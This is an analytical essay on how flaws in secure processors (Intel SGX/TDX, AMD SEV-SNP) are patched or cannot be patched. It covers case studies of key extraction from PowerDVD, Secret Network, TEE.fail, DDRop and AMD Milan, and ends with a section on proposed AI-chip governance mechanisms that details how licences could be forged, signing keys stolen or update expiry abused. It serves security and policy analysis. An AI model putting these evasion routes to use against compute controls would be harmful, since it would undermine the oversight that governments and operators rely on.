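Intel writes the microcode that fixes a flaw, but at the time of the study it normally reached a PC in a BIOS update from the maker of the computer or its motherboard. In *SGX.Fail*, a talk on the study, Genkin and Garman reported that these updates came out between 37 and 329 days after a flaw became public. The website gives a typical wait of almost two months. It also says that some products had the fix before disclosure and suggests that others never got it, so the talk's range cannot cover every product.

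Manufacturers are cautious with BIOS updates because a faulty one can leave a computer unable to start. Once an update is out, the owner still has to find it, install it by hand and restart the machine. Many home users have never done this.

Even a careful owner could therefore have an out-of-date device for months and no way to fix it. A relying party that required the patch from the first day would have shut out many such owners, but waiting would have left its secrets exposed to a published attack.

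### PowerDVD and the keys to Ultra HD films

AACS 2 succeeded AACS in 2015, when Ultra HD Blu-ray arrived. This time AACS LA showed the specification only to companies that signed strict confidentiality agreements, and set stricter rules for software players. CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play these discs on a PC. A moderator on CyberLink's forum explained in October 2021 that a licensed player had to protect the video with a hardware-enforced method, and that SGX was the only one available.

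PowerDVD ran its decryption code in an SGX enclave, and a server supplied the AACS 2 keys after checking the machine's attestation. The enclave was meant to stop keys from leaking out of PC memory, as they had in 2007, but it also made the films' security depend on users keeping their processors patched.

CyberLink's PowerDVD accepted a machine even when Intel's attestation service reported that it was out of date. The SGX requirement already ruled out many PCs, and according to SGX.Fail, it was impractical to make film viewers update their BIOS as well.

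The researchers took a PC with an older Intel processor that still had the Foreshadow flaw, for which Intel had issued a fix four years earlier. They extracted the processor's attestation key and used it to sign false attestations. The server could not distinguish their imitation enclave from a real one, so it sent them the AACS 2 keys. Intel's recovery process had put a warning about the old machine in the attestation result, but CyberLink had chosen not to act on it.

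Adam Batori, a member of the team, presented the results in *Full AACSess* at the Chaos Computer Club congress in December 2023. He gave the first public description of how AACS 2 works, played an Ultra HD disc on a platform that AACS LA had not approved, and called the work the first full compromise of the system. Ultra HD piracy probably began earlier, because Arusoft's copying program could already handle such discs in 2018. The PowerDVD case is better evidence of how a vendor treats outdated machines than of how much piracy results.

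Moving the keys into hardware made them harder to steal, but it also made repairs harder to deliver. WinDVD's users had mostly needed only a download, while CyberLink's customers would have needed new firmware from the manufacturers of dozens of computer models, and some manufacturers might never provide it.

### Secret Network: one seed for every transaction

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, copied across many independently run computers called nodes. Usually anyone can read it. Secret Network, launched in 2020, encrypts its transactions and processes them inside SGX enclaves on the nodes, so that even the people running the nodes cannot see the contents. Its currency was worth more than $100 million in total when Genkin and Garman gave their talk.

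Every node had to be able to process every transaction, so every enclave held the same private key, derived from a single number called the consensus seed. To send a transaction, a user's software created a temporary pair of keys and combined the private one with the network's public key to get a message key, which it used to encrypt the transaction. It then posted the encrypted transaction and the temporary public key on the blockchain. An enclave could compute the same message key from the temporary public key and the network's private key.

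Anyone else with the network's private key could do this too, for any transaction, old or new. The blockchain stores all transactions permanently, and anyone can download them. The seed was therefore a global secret, and a leak from one node would expose every private transaction since the chain began.

*ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw in most Intel processors of the 10th to 12th generations that let an attacker read data left over in the processor's caches. The paper reports that the attack extracted SGX attestation keys within a few seconds. The attack requires administrator rights, so it mainly threatened systems that relied on SGX to keep secrets from the administrator.

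| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers of ÆPIC Leak tell Intel privately |
| 9 August 2022 | They publish the flaw |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail team confirms that it affects Secret Network |
| 3 October 2022 | Secret Network's developers learn of the problem |
| 4 October 2022 | The developers stop all new nodes from registering |
| 2 November 2022 | They eject vulnerable nodes and readmit processor types without the flaw |
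| 29 November 2022 | Intel carries out TCB recovery for some of the affected processors |
| January 2023 | Planned recovery for popular servers and desktops |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for the recovery |

For the eight weeks from 9 August to 4 October, anyone could buy a cheap PC with a publicly known flaw and join the network. Intel's service still reported such machines as trusted. Registering cost one unit of the network's currency, worth less than a dollar. The researchers registered an ordinary PC and extracted the seed from it, although the network's documentation said that only servers could join and many people believed it.

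Intel had planned to wait seven months before marking machines without the ÆPIC Leak fixes as out of date, and it brought that date forward only after the SGX.Fail team reported its findings. That year it also postponed enforcement of an earlier set of fixes from July 2022 to as late as 18 April 2023, citing feedback from partners and faults in some of the affected products.

Secret Network's developers cut off new nodes without waiting for Intel, by cancelling their own access key to Intel's attestation service. New nodes could then no longer get the attestation they needed to join. This also shut out honest newcomers with fully patched machines, but existing nodes kept running and users could carry on as before. CyberLink had no option that caused so little disruption, because the people it would have shut out were its customers.

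The freeze could not retrieve copies of the seed from machines that had already joined, and their owners could still work on those copies offline later. Secret Network (2022) said it was confident that no data had leaked. Vulnerable machines made up less than 5 percent of the nodes that had joined. Only about 20 of these machines had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and the developers traced nearly all the others to people they knew.

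SGX.Fail replied that a careful attacker could have obtained the seed without registering the vulnerable machine on the blockchain, and so would not appear in the registration records. A known operator might also decide to extract the seed later. The small number of suspicious machines makes a theft unlikely, but Secret Network seems too confident, especially since Borrello and colleagues warned that the attack might leave no trace in ordinary log files.

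A thief could not have taken users' funds directly. The main danger was that someone could monitor the finances of everyone on the network, though tokens containing secret access codes were also at risk of theft. Secret Network began working on a way to replace the seed, which would protect future transactions but not past ones.

Secret Network had this feature by 2025, when researchers demonstrated a new attack on its test network. It replaced the seed, stopped accepting new nodes and limited membership to a list of machines it trusted. This response was much faster than the one in 2022, but it restricted a network that had been advertised as open to anyone. The developers planned to admit new nodes again by a vote, or without one if the nodes ran in Microsoft's cloud.

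### When Intel dropped SGX from consumer processors

CyberLink accepted outdated machines to avoid losing customers, but Intel soon dropped SGX from new desktop processors, which cut off many more people than a strict patching rule might have. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reported that the datasheets for Intel's 11th- and 12th-generation desktop processors listed SGX as deprecated. Intel confirmed that PCs with these processors could not play Ultra HD discs. Ordinary Blu-ray discs still worked.

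Intel kept SGX in its server processors, where it had found a market, but film players had no substitute for it on new PCs. The effect on customers was the same as if AACS LA had revoked every new Intel PC, although nobody had revoked a key or found their machines insecure.

CyberLink's support page *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* warned that new versions of Intel's drivers might also remove SGX support from older PCs that had it. It advised customers to keep their 7th- to 10th-generation processors and to check, before updating Windows or an Intel driver, that the new version still supported SGX. This gave honest customers a good reason to delay updates, even though renewability depends on people installing them promptly.

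According to CyberLink's support notices, the company stopped supporting Ultra HD playback in PowerDVD 20, 21 and 22 in November 2023, and from April 2025 it was no longer possible on Windows PCs at all. PowerDVD had been the only licensed program, so anyone who wanted to watch an Ultra HD disc on a PC after that needed unlicensed software. The change took playback away from people who had obeyed the rules without affecting those who used copying programs.

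Intel also withdraws support from processors that still have SGX. After a set date, it stops checking an old model for new flaws. According to Intel, that model can no longer get a positive attestation result from the next TCB recovery onwards. This is reasonable, because Intel cannot vouch for a processor it no longer checks, but it means that a working chip can be excluded from the system only because of its age.

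### The argument over grace periods

A grace period is the time between the release of a fix and the date when relying parties start treating machines without it as out of date. Intel introduced grace periods when SGX machines were mostly anonymous and often belonged to a relying party's customers, so the relying party could not patch them itself.

Intel's attestation service gave every relying party the same answer. Some software companies wanted a longer grace period, some a shorter one, and some none at all. Intel chose a length that satisfied most of them, but no single length could have suited both PowerDVD, whose customers might take years to update, and Secret Network, where one bad machine could expose everybody. Genkin and Garman complained that a single service put all of these users "in the same boat".

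Intel's newer system for data centres mostly removes this constraint, because relying parties check attestations themselves and can choose a different grace period for each application. A cloud company still cannot patch its whole fleet in a day, so Intel advises that relying parties may need to accept out-of-date machines, "within well-defined limits", to keep their businesses running.

Jethro Beekman of Fortanix, which sells software for secure enclaves, objected to how long the default delay had become. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that valid versions of the reference data used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel kept the old data valid for six months after the March 2024 recovery and for twelve months after the November 2024 recovery.

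His main concern was that a cloud company could present old data and put off security updates for a year without its customer noticing. Intel had signed both the old and the new data, so a relying party that checked only the signature could not tell which it had received. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025 Intel began to publish a signed list of recent recoveries by number, so relying parties can now check how old their data is.

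Several recoveries can fall within one twelve-month grace period. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* announced that relying parties could request the data for any recovery from the default to the newest, not just those two. By the dates in Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a relying party that had never changed its settings was still using the data from recovery 18, which dated from autumn 2024, when Intel disclosed recovery 21 in February 2026.

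A twelve-month default would have been long enough for even the slowest BIOS update in Genkin and Garman's range, which took 329 days. But it gives every manufacturer about as long as the slowest one needed, when the typical wait was under two months. A cautious relying party can opt out of the default, but only if it knows that it needs to.

A grace period is easiest to justify when whoever gets the extra time also bears the risk. A hospital that runs its own servers can reasonably wait until the weekend to patch them. In Beekman's example, however, the cloud company saves itself work while its customer's data is exposed, and PowerDVD viewers avoided a nuisance while the studios bore the risk. When someone else bears the risk, that party should decide how long the grace period lasts, so it needs to know which machines are out of date and for how long.

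### Revocation that nobody expects to happen

CyberLink could have refused outdated machines at any time, but attackers had little to fear because doing so would have hurt CyberLink more than them. The film industry had faced the same problem before. The studios could not realistically cancel a major DVD manufacturer's keys, and AACS LA hesitated to revoke a popular HD DVD drive.

A threat to shut out unpatched devices also does little to make suppliers release fixes sooner if it is not enforced. If PowerDVD had stopped working on unpatched PCs, angry customers would have complained to the computer makers, who might then have released BIOS updates sooner. Because it kept working, few viewers had reason to ask for an update. This leniency probably helped keep updates slow, and the slow updates made it harder to shut out unpatched PCs.

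One solution is to make updates faster and automatic, as Genkin and Garman called for in future secure processors. If nearly all honest users' machines are patched within days, a relying party can refuse the rest without losing many customers, and an attacker can no longer hide among many unpatched machines.

Another option is to decide in advance when to refuse out-of-date devices. SGX.Fail suggested that Secret Network could freeze registration automatically when anyone disclosed a serious flaw in SGX, which would have closed the eight-week gap in 2022. Some proposals for AI chips would go further and stop a chip from working if its owner missed a compulsory update. A fixed deadline makes the threat believable, but it must allow time to produce the repair. Given the delays that Genkin and Garman measured, a 90-day limit would have shut down some machines months before their owners had a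 repair to install.

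## Flaws and secrets that no update can reach

TCB recovery worked after Foreshadow because new microcode could get around the flaw and the root secrets in the processors' fuses were still safe. Every update scheme depends on some parts of a device that nobody can change after sale:

- **Circuits.** The manufacturer etches them into the chip.
- **Boot code in read-only memory.** This code, known as the boot ROM, is the first that the chip runs when someone switches it on.
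- **Fused secrets.** SGX's root secrets are an example, and AMD's server processors have them too.

Manufacturers have good reasons to make these parts permanent. Before a chip runs new firmware, some code has to check the firmware's signature. If that code could be updated too, something else would have to check its updates, and so on. The chain has to end in code that nobody can rewrite, or an attacker could change it to accept his own firmware. Likewise, a chip whose working keys have leaked needs a secret that hasn't leaked, so it can prove to the manufacturer that it is genuine and get new keys.

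But the manufacturer cannot rewrite these parts either. An update runs after the boot ROM, so it cannot stop the boot ROM from accepting bad firmware. New keys are useless if the attacker knows the secret they are derived from. Updates can steer data away from some faulty circuits, but not from a circuit that all the data must pass through.

Some flaws close to this layer can still be contained. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), a paper on AMD's server processors, mentions EntrySign, an attack on how AMD chips check microcode updates. EntrySign let attackers load their own microcode, but AMD released new firmware and microcode with higher security version numbers, so relying parties could tell which machines had the fix. Two recent cases could not be remedied this way.

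### Memory encryption that repeats itself

A server's processor and memory are separate chips, so data travels between them along wires called the memory bus. Secure processors encrypt the data before it leaves, so someone who taps the wires cannot read it.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on this encryption that they first disclosed in October 2025. They monitored the memory bus of current Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. On fully updated Intel machines, they extracted the key that Intel certifies for each processor. They could then sign SGX and TDX attestations for unprotected software, and those attestations passed as coming from an up-to-date machine. The attack also exposed signing keys inside virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent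 of TDX.

Nvidia's attestation for AI chips also failed, although the researchers had not extracted a key from an Nvidia chip. According to SecurityWeek, they explained that Nvidia's system relies on the processor's protected virtual machine. With a forged attestation from the processor, they could pass off a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and run AI workloads without protection.

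The cause is deterministic encryption, in which the same input always gives the same output. Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at one place in memory. Every "yes" written there produces the same scrambled block, and every "no" produces another. An observer cannot unscramble either block, but he can see when the answer changes. Once he learns which block means "yes", he can read every later answer. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the attack as building a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their unencrypted ones.

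Intel's earlier SGX processors for PCs did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel adopted deterministic encryption to raise the limit to a terabyte. The usual way to avoid repeated ciphertext is to mix in a counter that changes with each write, but the processor then has to store and protect the counters. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would take up an eighth as much space as the data, and the processor would have to check the counters whenever it read from memory. Some tradeoff of this kind was probably unavoidable in protecting whole virtual machines.

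TCB recovery cannot fix this. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. Intel could cancel a stolen key and have the processor compute a new one, but an attacker with the same equipment could extract the new key too. Raising the security version number would mark machines as out of date, but their owners would have no update to install. Software can be written to hide the repetition, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that this was likely to be expensive.

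### What the vendors promised

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised their products would withstand such attacks. Intel wrote that the research did not change its view that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. The attacks affected its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it had given a similar answer about another physical attack.

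Chuang and colleagues accept that the vendors had excluded physical attacks, but point out that customers rely on the products for more than the vendors promise. The vendors designed these processors for data centres, where the operator keeps intruders out, yet many customers use them so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if it presents a valid attestation. These networks had dismissed physical attacks as too expensive to matter outside a laboratory.

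The vendors' position is consistent, but it does not fully explain which flaws they choose to fix. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD also called another flaw "outside the threat model", yet it released firmware updates to address it for several generations of server processors in November and December 2025. AMD will evidently fix flaws it has not promised to fix when a firmware update is enough, but customers cannot expect the same when the only remedy is a new chip.

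In September 2026 a different team published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), which describes a $159 device they built to interfere with data on its way to memory instead of only observing it. Some of the team had published an attack on the previous generation of server memory a year earlier. According to SecurityWeek, they predicted then that newer memory would also be vulnerable, because nobody had fixed the underlying cause.

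Their attack exploits the lack of a guarantee, called freshness, that the processor is reading the latest version of its data. Old encrypted data still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot detect that the data is out of date. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to make their own virtual machine attest that it had started with software it was not running. The processor signed the false statement with its genuine key. Cancelling that key would not solve the problem, because its replacement could sign the same false statement. An optional stronger mode in TDX protects other customers' virtual machines from tampering but does not stop this forgery.

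De Meulemeester and colleagues answered the objection that their attack requires physical access. Their device needs one brief visit to the machine, after which the attack runs entirely in software. A rogue technician could make that visit, someone could tamper with the memory during shipping, or a government could compel access. Confidential computing is supposed to protect data from these people too. Excluding physical attacks is even harder to accept when a rule is enforced on the machine's owner, who can access it at any time.

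New hardware that resists such attacks has been slow to arrive. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November 2026 that AMD was building physical protection into silicon, but apparently into Versal Gen 2, a family of reprogrammable chips, rather than its EPYC server processors.

### Proving where a machine stands

If the processor cannot withstand an attacker with physical access, a relying party may want evidence that it is in a guarded building. Ordinary attestations do not provide this. For example, Google publishes the firmware that its cloud's TDX virtual machines use. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, anyone can run that firmware on a TDX machine in a basement and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google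 data centre.

Some cloud companies already sign their own statements. Microsoft's Azure adds a certificate showing that a virtual machine is running in its cloud, and Google was reportedly working on something similar. Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement that would let any hosting company do this. Each Intel attestation contains an identity number for the machine, and the hosting company signs a statement that it controls the machine with that number. If the hosting company suspects that someone has stolen the machine's keys, it can reset the machine to give it a new number. Forgeries that use the old number then no longer match a current endorsement. When the post appeared, Intel had not released the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

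Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain organisations, relies on human witnesses, so it does not need the hosting company's signature. The witnesses check that a particular processor is under a known provider's control and add it to a register. They must do this one processor at a time, which is hardly practical for a large cloud. More automated versions have been proposed but not built.

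The network connection is a weak point too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can silently divert a customer's connection to a compromised server while the customer checks the attestation of a genuine one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages was among those affected. A register of well-guarded machines is of limited use if the customer's data ends up on another machine.

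### AMD's keys for each firmware version

An attacker can steal a fixed secret without physically tampering with the hardware. Early versions of AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) signed attestations with an endorsement key that stayed the same for the life of the chip. The signed statement included the firmware version, but the key did not depend on it. Shen and Qin describe how an attacker could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign a statement that the machine had the newest version. Updating the firmware afterwards did not help, because the stolen key was still valid.

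SEV-SNP, which arrived with the third-generation EPYC processors (Milan), replaced this with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. As in SGX, a chain of one-way functions keeps older code from computing the keys of newer versions. AMD's chain starts from the root seed in the chip's fuses, which serves as the secret for version 255, the highest possible. The boot ROM gives the bootloader, the first firmware it loads, only the secret for the bootloader's own version. The chip repeats the process for the SEV firmware and the microcode, so the final key depends on all three version numbers. The boot ROM also locks the seed so that no later code can read it until the machine is switched off and on again.

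CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021) records an early test of the design, a flaw in the boot ROM of third-generation EPYC processors. The boot ROM did not properly check encrypted firmware after decrypting it, so an attacker could run their own code on the small security processor that signs attestations. AMD could not change the boot ROM, but it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. Anyone who controls a server with one of these processors can still install the old firmware and exploit the flaw, as Shen and Qin demonstrated. On its own, the exploit gives them only the old version's keys, which a careful relying party rejects.

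### The seed beneath the versions

This containment worked only while the root seed stayed secret. In May 2026 Shen and Qin reported that they had extracted it from a Milan processor. They started from the old firmware and found that the lock on the chip's fuses blocked direct reads of the seed but left another way to recover it. With the seed they could compute the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released, and forge attestations for any of them.

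Other researchers had obtained such seeds in 2021 by interfering with a chip's power supply. The new attack is harder for AMD to dismiss because it used only software. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a customer from whoever controls the server's software, and AMD had explicitly promised that it would prevent a return to older firmware.

The full attack is known to work only on Milan. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) lists the products affected by its first step, which exploits the boot ROM:

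| Processors | AMD's advice | Do they have versioned keys? |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Milan) | Use firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards | Yes |
| EPYC Embedded 7003 | Use firmware from EmbMilanPI 1.0.0.1 onwards | Yes, on chips with SEV-SNP |
| Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX | Protect the memory chip that holds the firmware from unauthorised changes | No |

That step fails on AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs, which also check firmware after decrypting it. Shen and Qin did not establish whether the fuses in those chips have the same weakness.

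AMD's public notice of 12 May 2026 describes the first step as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is "not possible on modern firmware". The notice does not mention the root seed, whose extraction Shen and Qin had reported separately on 8 April. Three weeks after that report, AMD replied that its internal expert believed no action was necessary, because the attacker would first have to exploit the older, known vulnerability.

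This reply is unconvincing. The attacker in AMD's own threat model controls the server and can choose its firmware, so needing an old version is hardly an obstacle. He also needs to run the old version only once. After that he can install the newest firmware, or claim to have done so, and his forged attestations will look the same as genuine ones. A customer who follows AMD's advice and insists on modern firmware cannot tell whether the server is really running it.

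### Two kinds of rollback protection

A chip can refuse to run old firmware, or it can run the firmware but withhold the keys of newer versions. Milan only withholds keys. This lets honest owners return to an earlier version if an update causes trouble, but it also means the root seed must be safe from every bootloader AMD has ever signed for the chip. Copies of the 2021 firmware still exist, and because AMD cannot recall a signature, the boot ROM will accept them for as long as Milan chips work.

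To refuse old firmware, a chip needs a permanent record of which versions to accept. One common method is to burn another fuse with each important security release, since a burned fuse cannot be restored. If Milan's boot ROM had checked such a record, an updated server would not have loaded the vulnerable bootloader, and Shen and Qin would have needed a different attack.

This protection has drawbacks too. An owner cannot go back to older firmware if an update turns out to be faulty, which may matter a great deal to a company with thousands of servers. It also protects only chips that someone has already updated, so an attacker could look for a processor that had never run the newer firmware, unless the manufacturer had burned the fuse before selling it. Refusing old firmware therefore works best alongside versioned keys.

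Shen and Qin suggest other changes, including hardware that prevents anyone from altering the seed's fuses after manufacture. AMD could also make the keys depend on the firmware's contents instead of only its version number, so that malicious firmware would produce the wrong key. But that would remove the ability to vouch for older versions, and AMD could no longer issue several releases under one number. The changes to the fuses and the boot ROM would require new chips.

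### The remedies that remain

When nobody can repair a flaw, the manufacturer or relying party can revoke the whole generation, guard the machines, accept weaker claims or replace the hardware.

Revocation would be the quickest response. Each Milan chip has its own root seed, so stealing one does not expose the others, unlike the leak of the HDCP master matrix. If AMD knew which chip's seed had been stolen, relying parties could refuse that chip alone. But they cannot detect the theft from a forged attestation, and an attacker needs only one Milan chip that they still accept. To be certain, a relying party has to refuse every Milan chip, and honest owners lose a feature they paid for. Refusing all hardware with the memory-bus flaw would be close to giving up on the technology. Chuang and colleagues wrote that the flaw affected nearly all the server-based secure hardware then on sale, so customers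 would have had few alternatives.

The machines can stay in use if they are guarded. Chuang and colleagues suggest that relying parties could accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure buildings. After an earlier extraction of AMD's keys, a researcher made a similar proposal, that cloud providers keep a list of trusted chip keys, according to TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors*. Robert Buhren, who had worked on the original attack, confirmed that the proposal would work but pointed out that customers would have to trust their cloud provider, which they had bought secure processors largely to avoid.

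Guards make memory-bus attacks much harder. Ritual's developer notes that an outsider would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric checks, attach it to a running server and retrieve the results, all without anyone reporting it. Guards don't help if the operator is the attacker, and physical security doesn't stop a software attack like the one on Milan. Tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips would be meant to provide some of this protection without a trusted operator.

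Secret Network also became less open when it restricted its membership. According to the forum post, every other blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled who could join or began to do so.

A relying party can instead accept that the hardware protects less than it had hoped. It might rely on a secure processor to stop a remote hacker or a curious employee, but not a determined owner, and keep its most valuable secrets elsewhere. This requires no new equipment, but rules out uses that needed the stronger protection. If the relying party needs a correct result rather than secrecy, it can have several independent operators run the same job, since one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result. If the data is secret, adding operators increases the risk of a leak, because each one that holds the data could leak it.

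Replacing the hardware is the only way to remove the flaw itself, but it is also the slowest remedy. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX from later server processors but support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Owners who replace their servers sooner have to pay for new ones while the old ones still work.

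They also need to know that the new chip fixes the particular flaw. AMD's Zen 5 processors block the boot ROM attack that works on Milan, but Chuang and colleagues used Zen 5 machines in their memory-bus experiments. A company that replaced its Milan servers with Zen 5 machines would therefore still be vulnerable to the memory-bus attack. Fixing the memory encryption would require a design that protects a terabyte of memory without repeating ciphertext or accepting old data, while keeping the loss of speed and storage within what customers would tolerate. Chuang and colleagues describe that as a question for further research.

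## What proposed AI chip rules leave revisable and what they fix in silicon

AMD cannot change the boot ROM of a Milan processor. But many of the AI chips that governments may want to regulate have not been designed yet, so engineers can still choose which parts to make permanent. Policy researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for proposed parts of an AI chip or its server that would report on or limit how the chip is used. Four such designs are detailed enough to assess what a break would expose, who would notice it, what the operator could cancel or repair, and who would bear the cost.

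### Firmware licences that run out

The simplest design works like a prepaid electricity meter. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a chip that stops computing unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number, and allows a fixed number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's circuits). Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

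The chip's firmware handles the licence in four steps:

1. It checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, using a public key stored in the firmware.
3. It records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

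The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. The regulator revokes a chip by no longer issuing licences for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a milder version from the RAND Corporation, in which a chip without a licence drops to 1 percent of its normal performance.

Some existing chips may already have the necessary parts. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 lists firmware checks and rollback protection. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. But an update reaches a chip only if its owner installs it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would matter much to someone who had already smuggled a chip and could keep the old firmware on it indefinitely.

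The system depends on two signing keys, neither of which is on the chip. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that has no licence check, and someone who stole the regulator's key could sign licences for any chip whose ID they knew.

If the regulator's key leaked, the manufacturer could release firmware containing a new public key. Honest owners would have to install it, because the regulator's new licences would not work without it. An owner with forged licences would keep the old firmware, which would still accept them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each licence also state the oldest firmware version it works with, so that an owner who skipped an update could not keep using the chip. A forger could get around this by writing any version number he likes into his licences. An unpatched SGX machine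 has to pass a relying party's check before it receives any secrets, but an AI chip working for its own owner faces no such check.

The licence check has a similar weakness. A revoked AACS player lacks a key it needs to decrypt the film, whereas an unlicensed AI chip can still do arithmetic unless its firmware stops it. Petrie and Aarne note that someone can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware by interfering with its power supply. Petrie responds that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also propose firmware licensing in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect it to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, but don't expect perfect security.

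Even keeping track of used licences is awkward. The safest place to record them is in fuses, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, a hundred six-day licences would last 600 days. The regulator could issue larger licences, but then a revoked chip would run for longer. Or the chip could put a fresh random number in each request and accept only a licence containing that number, so it would not need a permanent record.

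The regulator might never notice that its key had been stolen. Forged licences pass directly from the thief to the chip's owner, who can keep requesting genuine ones to avoid suspicion. Random inspections could reveal missing chips, and the regulator could then stop licensing them, but a chip running on forged licences would keep working. Honest owners bear most of the everyday burden, since they have to request and load licences and lose any unused allowance when they switch a chip off.

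### A second processor with rules that signers can change

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would move the rule into a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, places this guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data and instructions passing in and out. It could confirm, for instance, that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block work that broke a rule.

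A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its statements. The mechanism could also blow fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

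The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so changing them requires a firmware update. The processor accepts an update only if at least k of n designated parties, possibly governments, have signed it. A thief would therefore need k keys to force an update through, while any n − k + 1 parties could block one by refusing to sign. With five parties and a threshold of three, it takes three stolen keys to force an update or three refusals to block one. If the threshold were five, a thief would need all five keys, but any single party could block every update.

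An update can also change the list of signers. If one government loses its key, the others can sign an update that removes it, if enough of them remain to reach the threshold. This is an advantage over the firmware licence, where one stolen key is enough. But someone who stole k keys could use the same feature to remove the honest signers and take over every device that installed the update.

Each device also has its own signing key. The damage from a stolen key would depend on the rule being enforced. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says that an attacker would have to compromise many chips to evade limits on AI development, but might need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Revoking that device's key would stop other devices from trusting it in future but would not retrieve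 the model.

A firmware update cannot strengthen a chip's enclosure, so if an attacker found a reliable way through it, the only complete repair would be new hardware. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest American government rating for tamper resistance, and those were made for cryptography, not for AI chips, which run hot and use a lot of power. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers did break an older IBM model, and it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a government.

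Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices to find any sabotaged during manufacture. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a compromised batch of a thousand. Sampling would not detect tampering after sale, so Aarne and Petrie rely on chip tracking, inspections and intelligence agencies for that.

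### Update expiry and the risk of a general lockdown

An owner who dislikes a new rule could refuse to install it, so every flexHEG update has an expiry date. Petrie and colleagues suggest a lifetime of about three months. If a clock on the device reaches the expiry date before the owner installs a newer update, the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip. Aarne and Petrie would start with lifetimes of perhaps a month while engineers are still finding bugs, then lengthen them.

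They also considered a gentler arrangement based on version attestation, in which each chip would sign a statement of which firmware it was running and governments would pressure owners whose firmware was out of date. If the chips lacked rollback protection, an owner could attest to the new version and then secretly return to the old one. Rollback protection would prevent this, but it would give each government a reason to install a restrictive update last, because for a while only its chips could do what the update forbids. An expiry date would limit how long a government could wait.

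Expiry also means a dispute among the signers could stop every device. Aarne and Petrie's basic plan requires all the signers to approve a rule change, so any one of them could block the next update and let the current one expire. They give the example of a state that has found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

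The main proposed remedy is to require fewer signers to extend the life of the current update than to approve a new one. Setting the number needed for an extension is difficult. If one signer is enough, a government could publicly agree to a stricter update, secretly sign an extension of the old one, and use it in some of its data centres. If there are three signers and an extension requires a majority, two of them can threaten the third with a shutdown.

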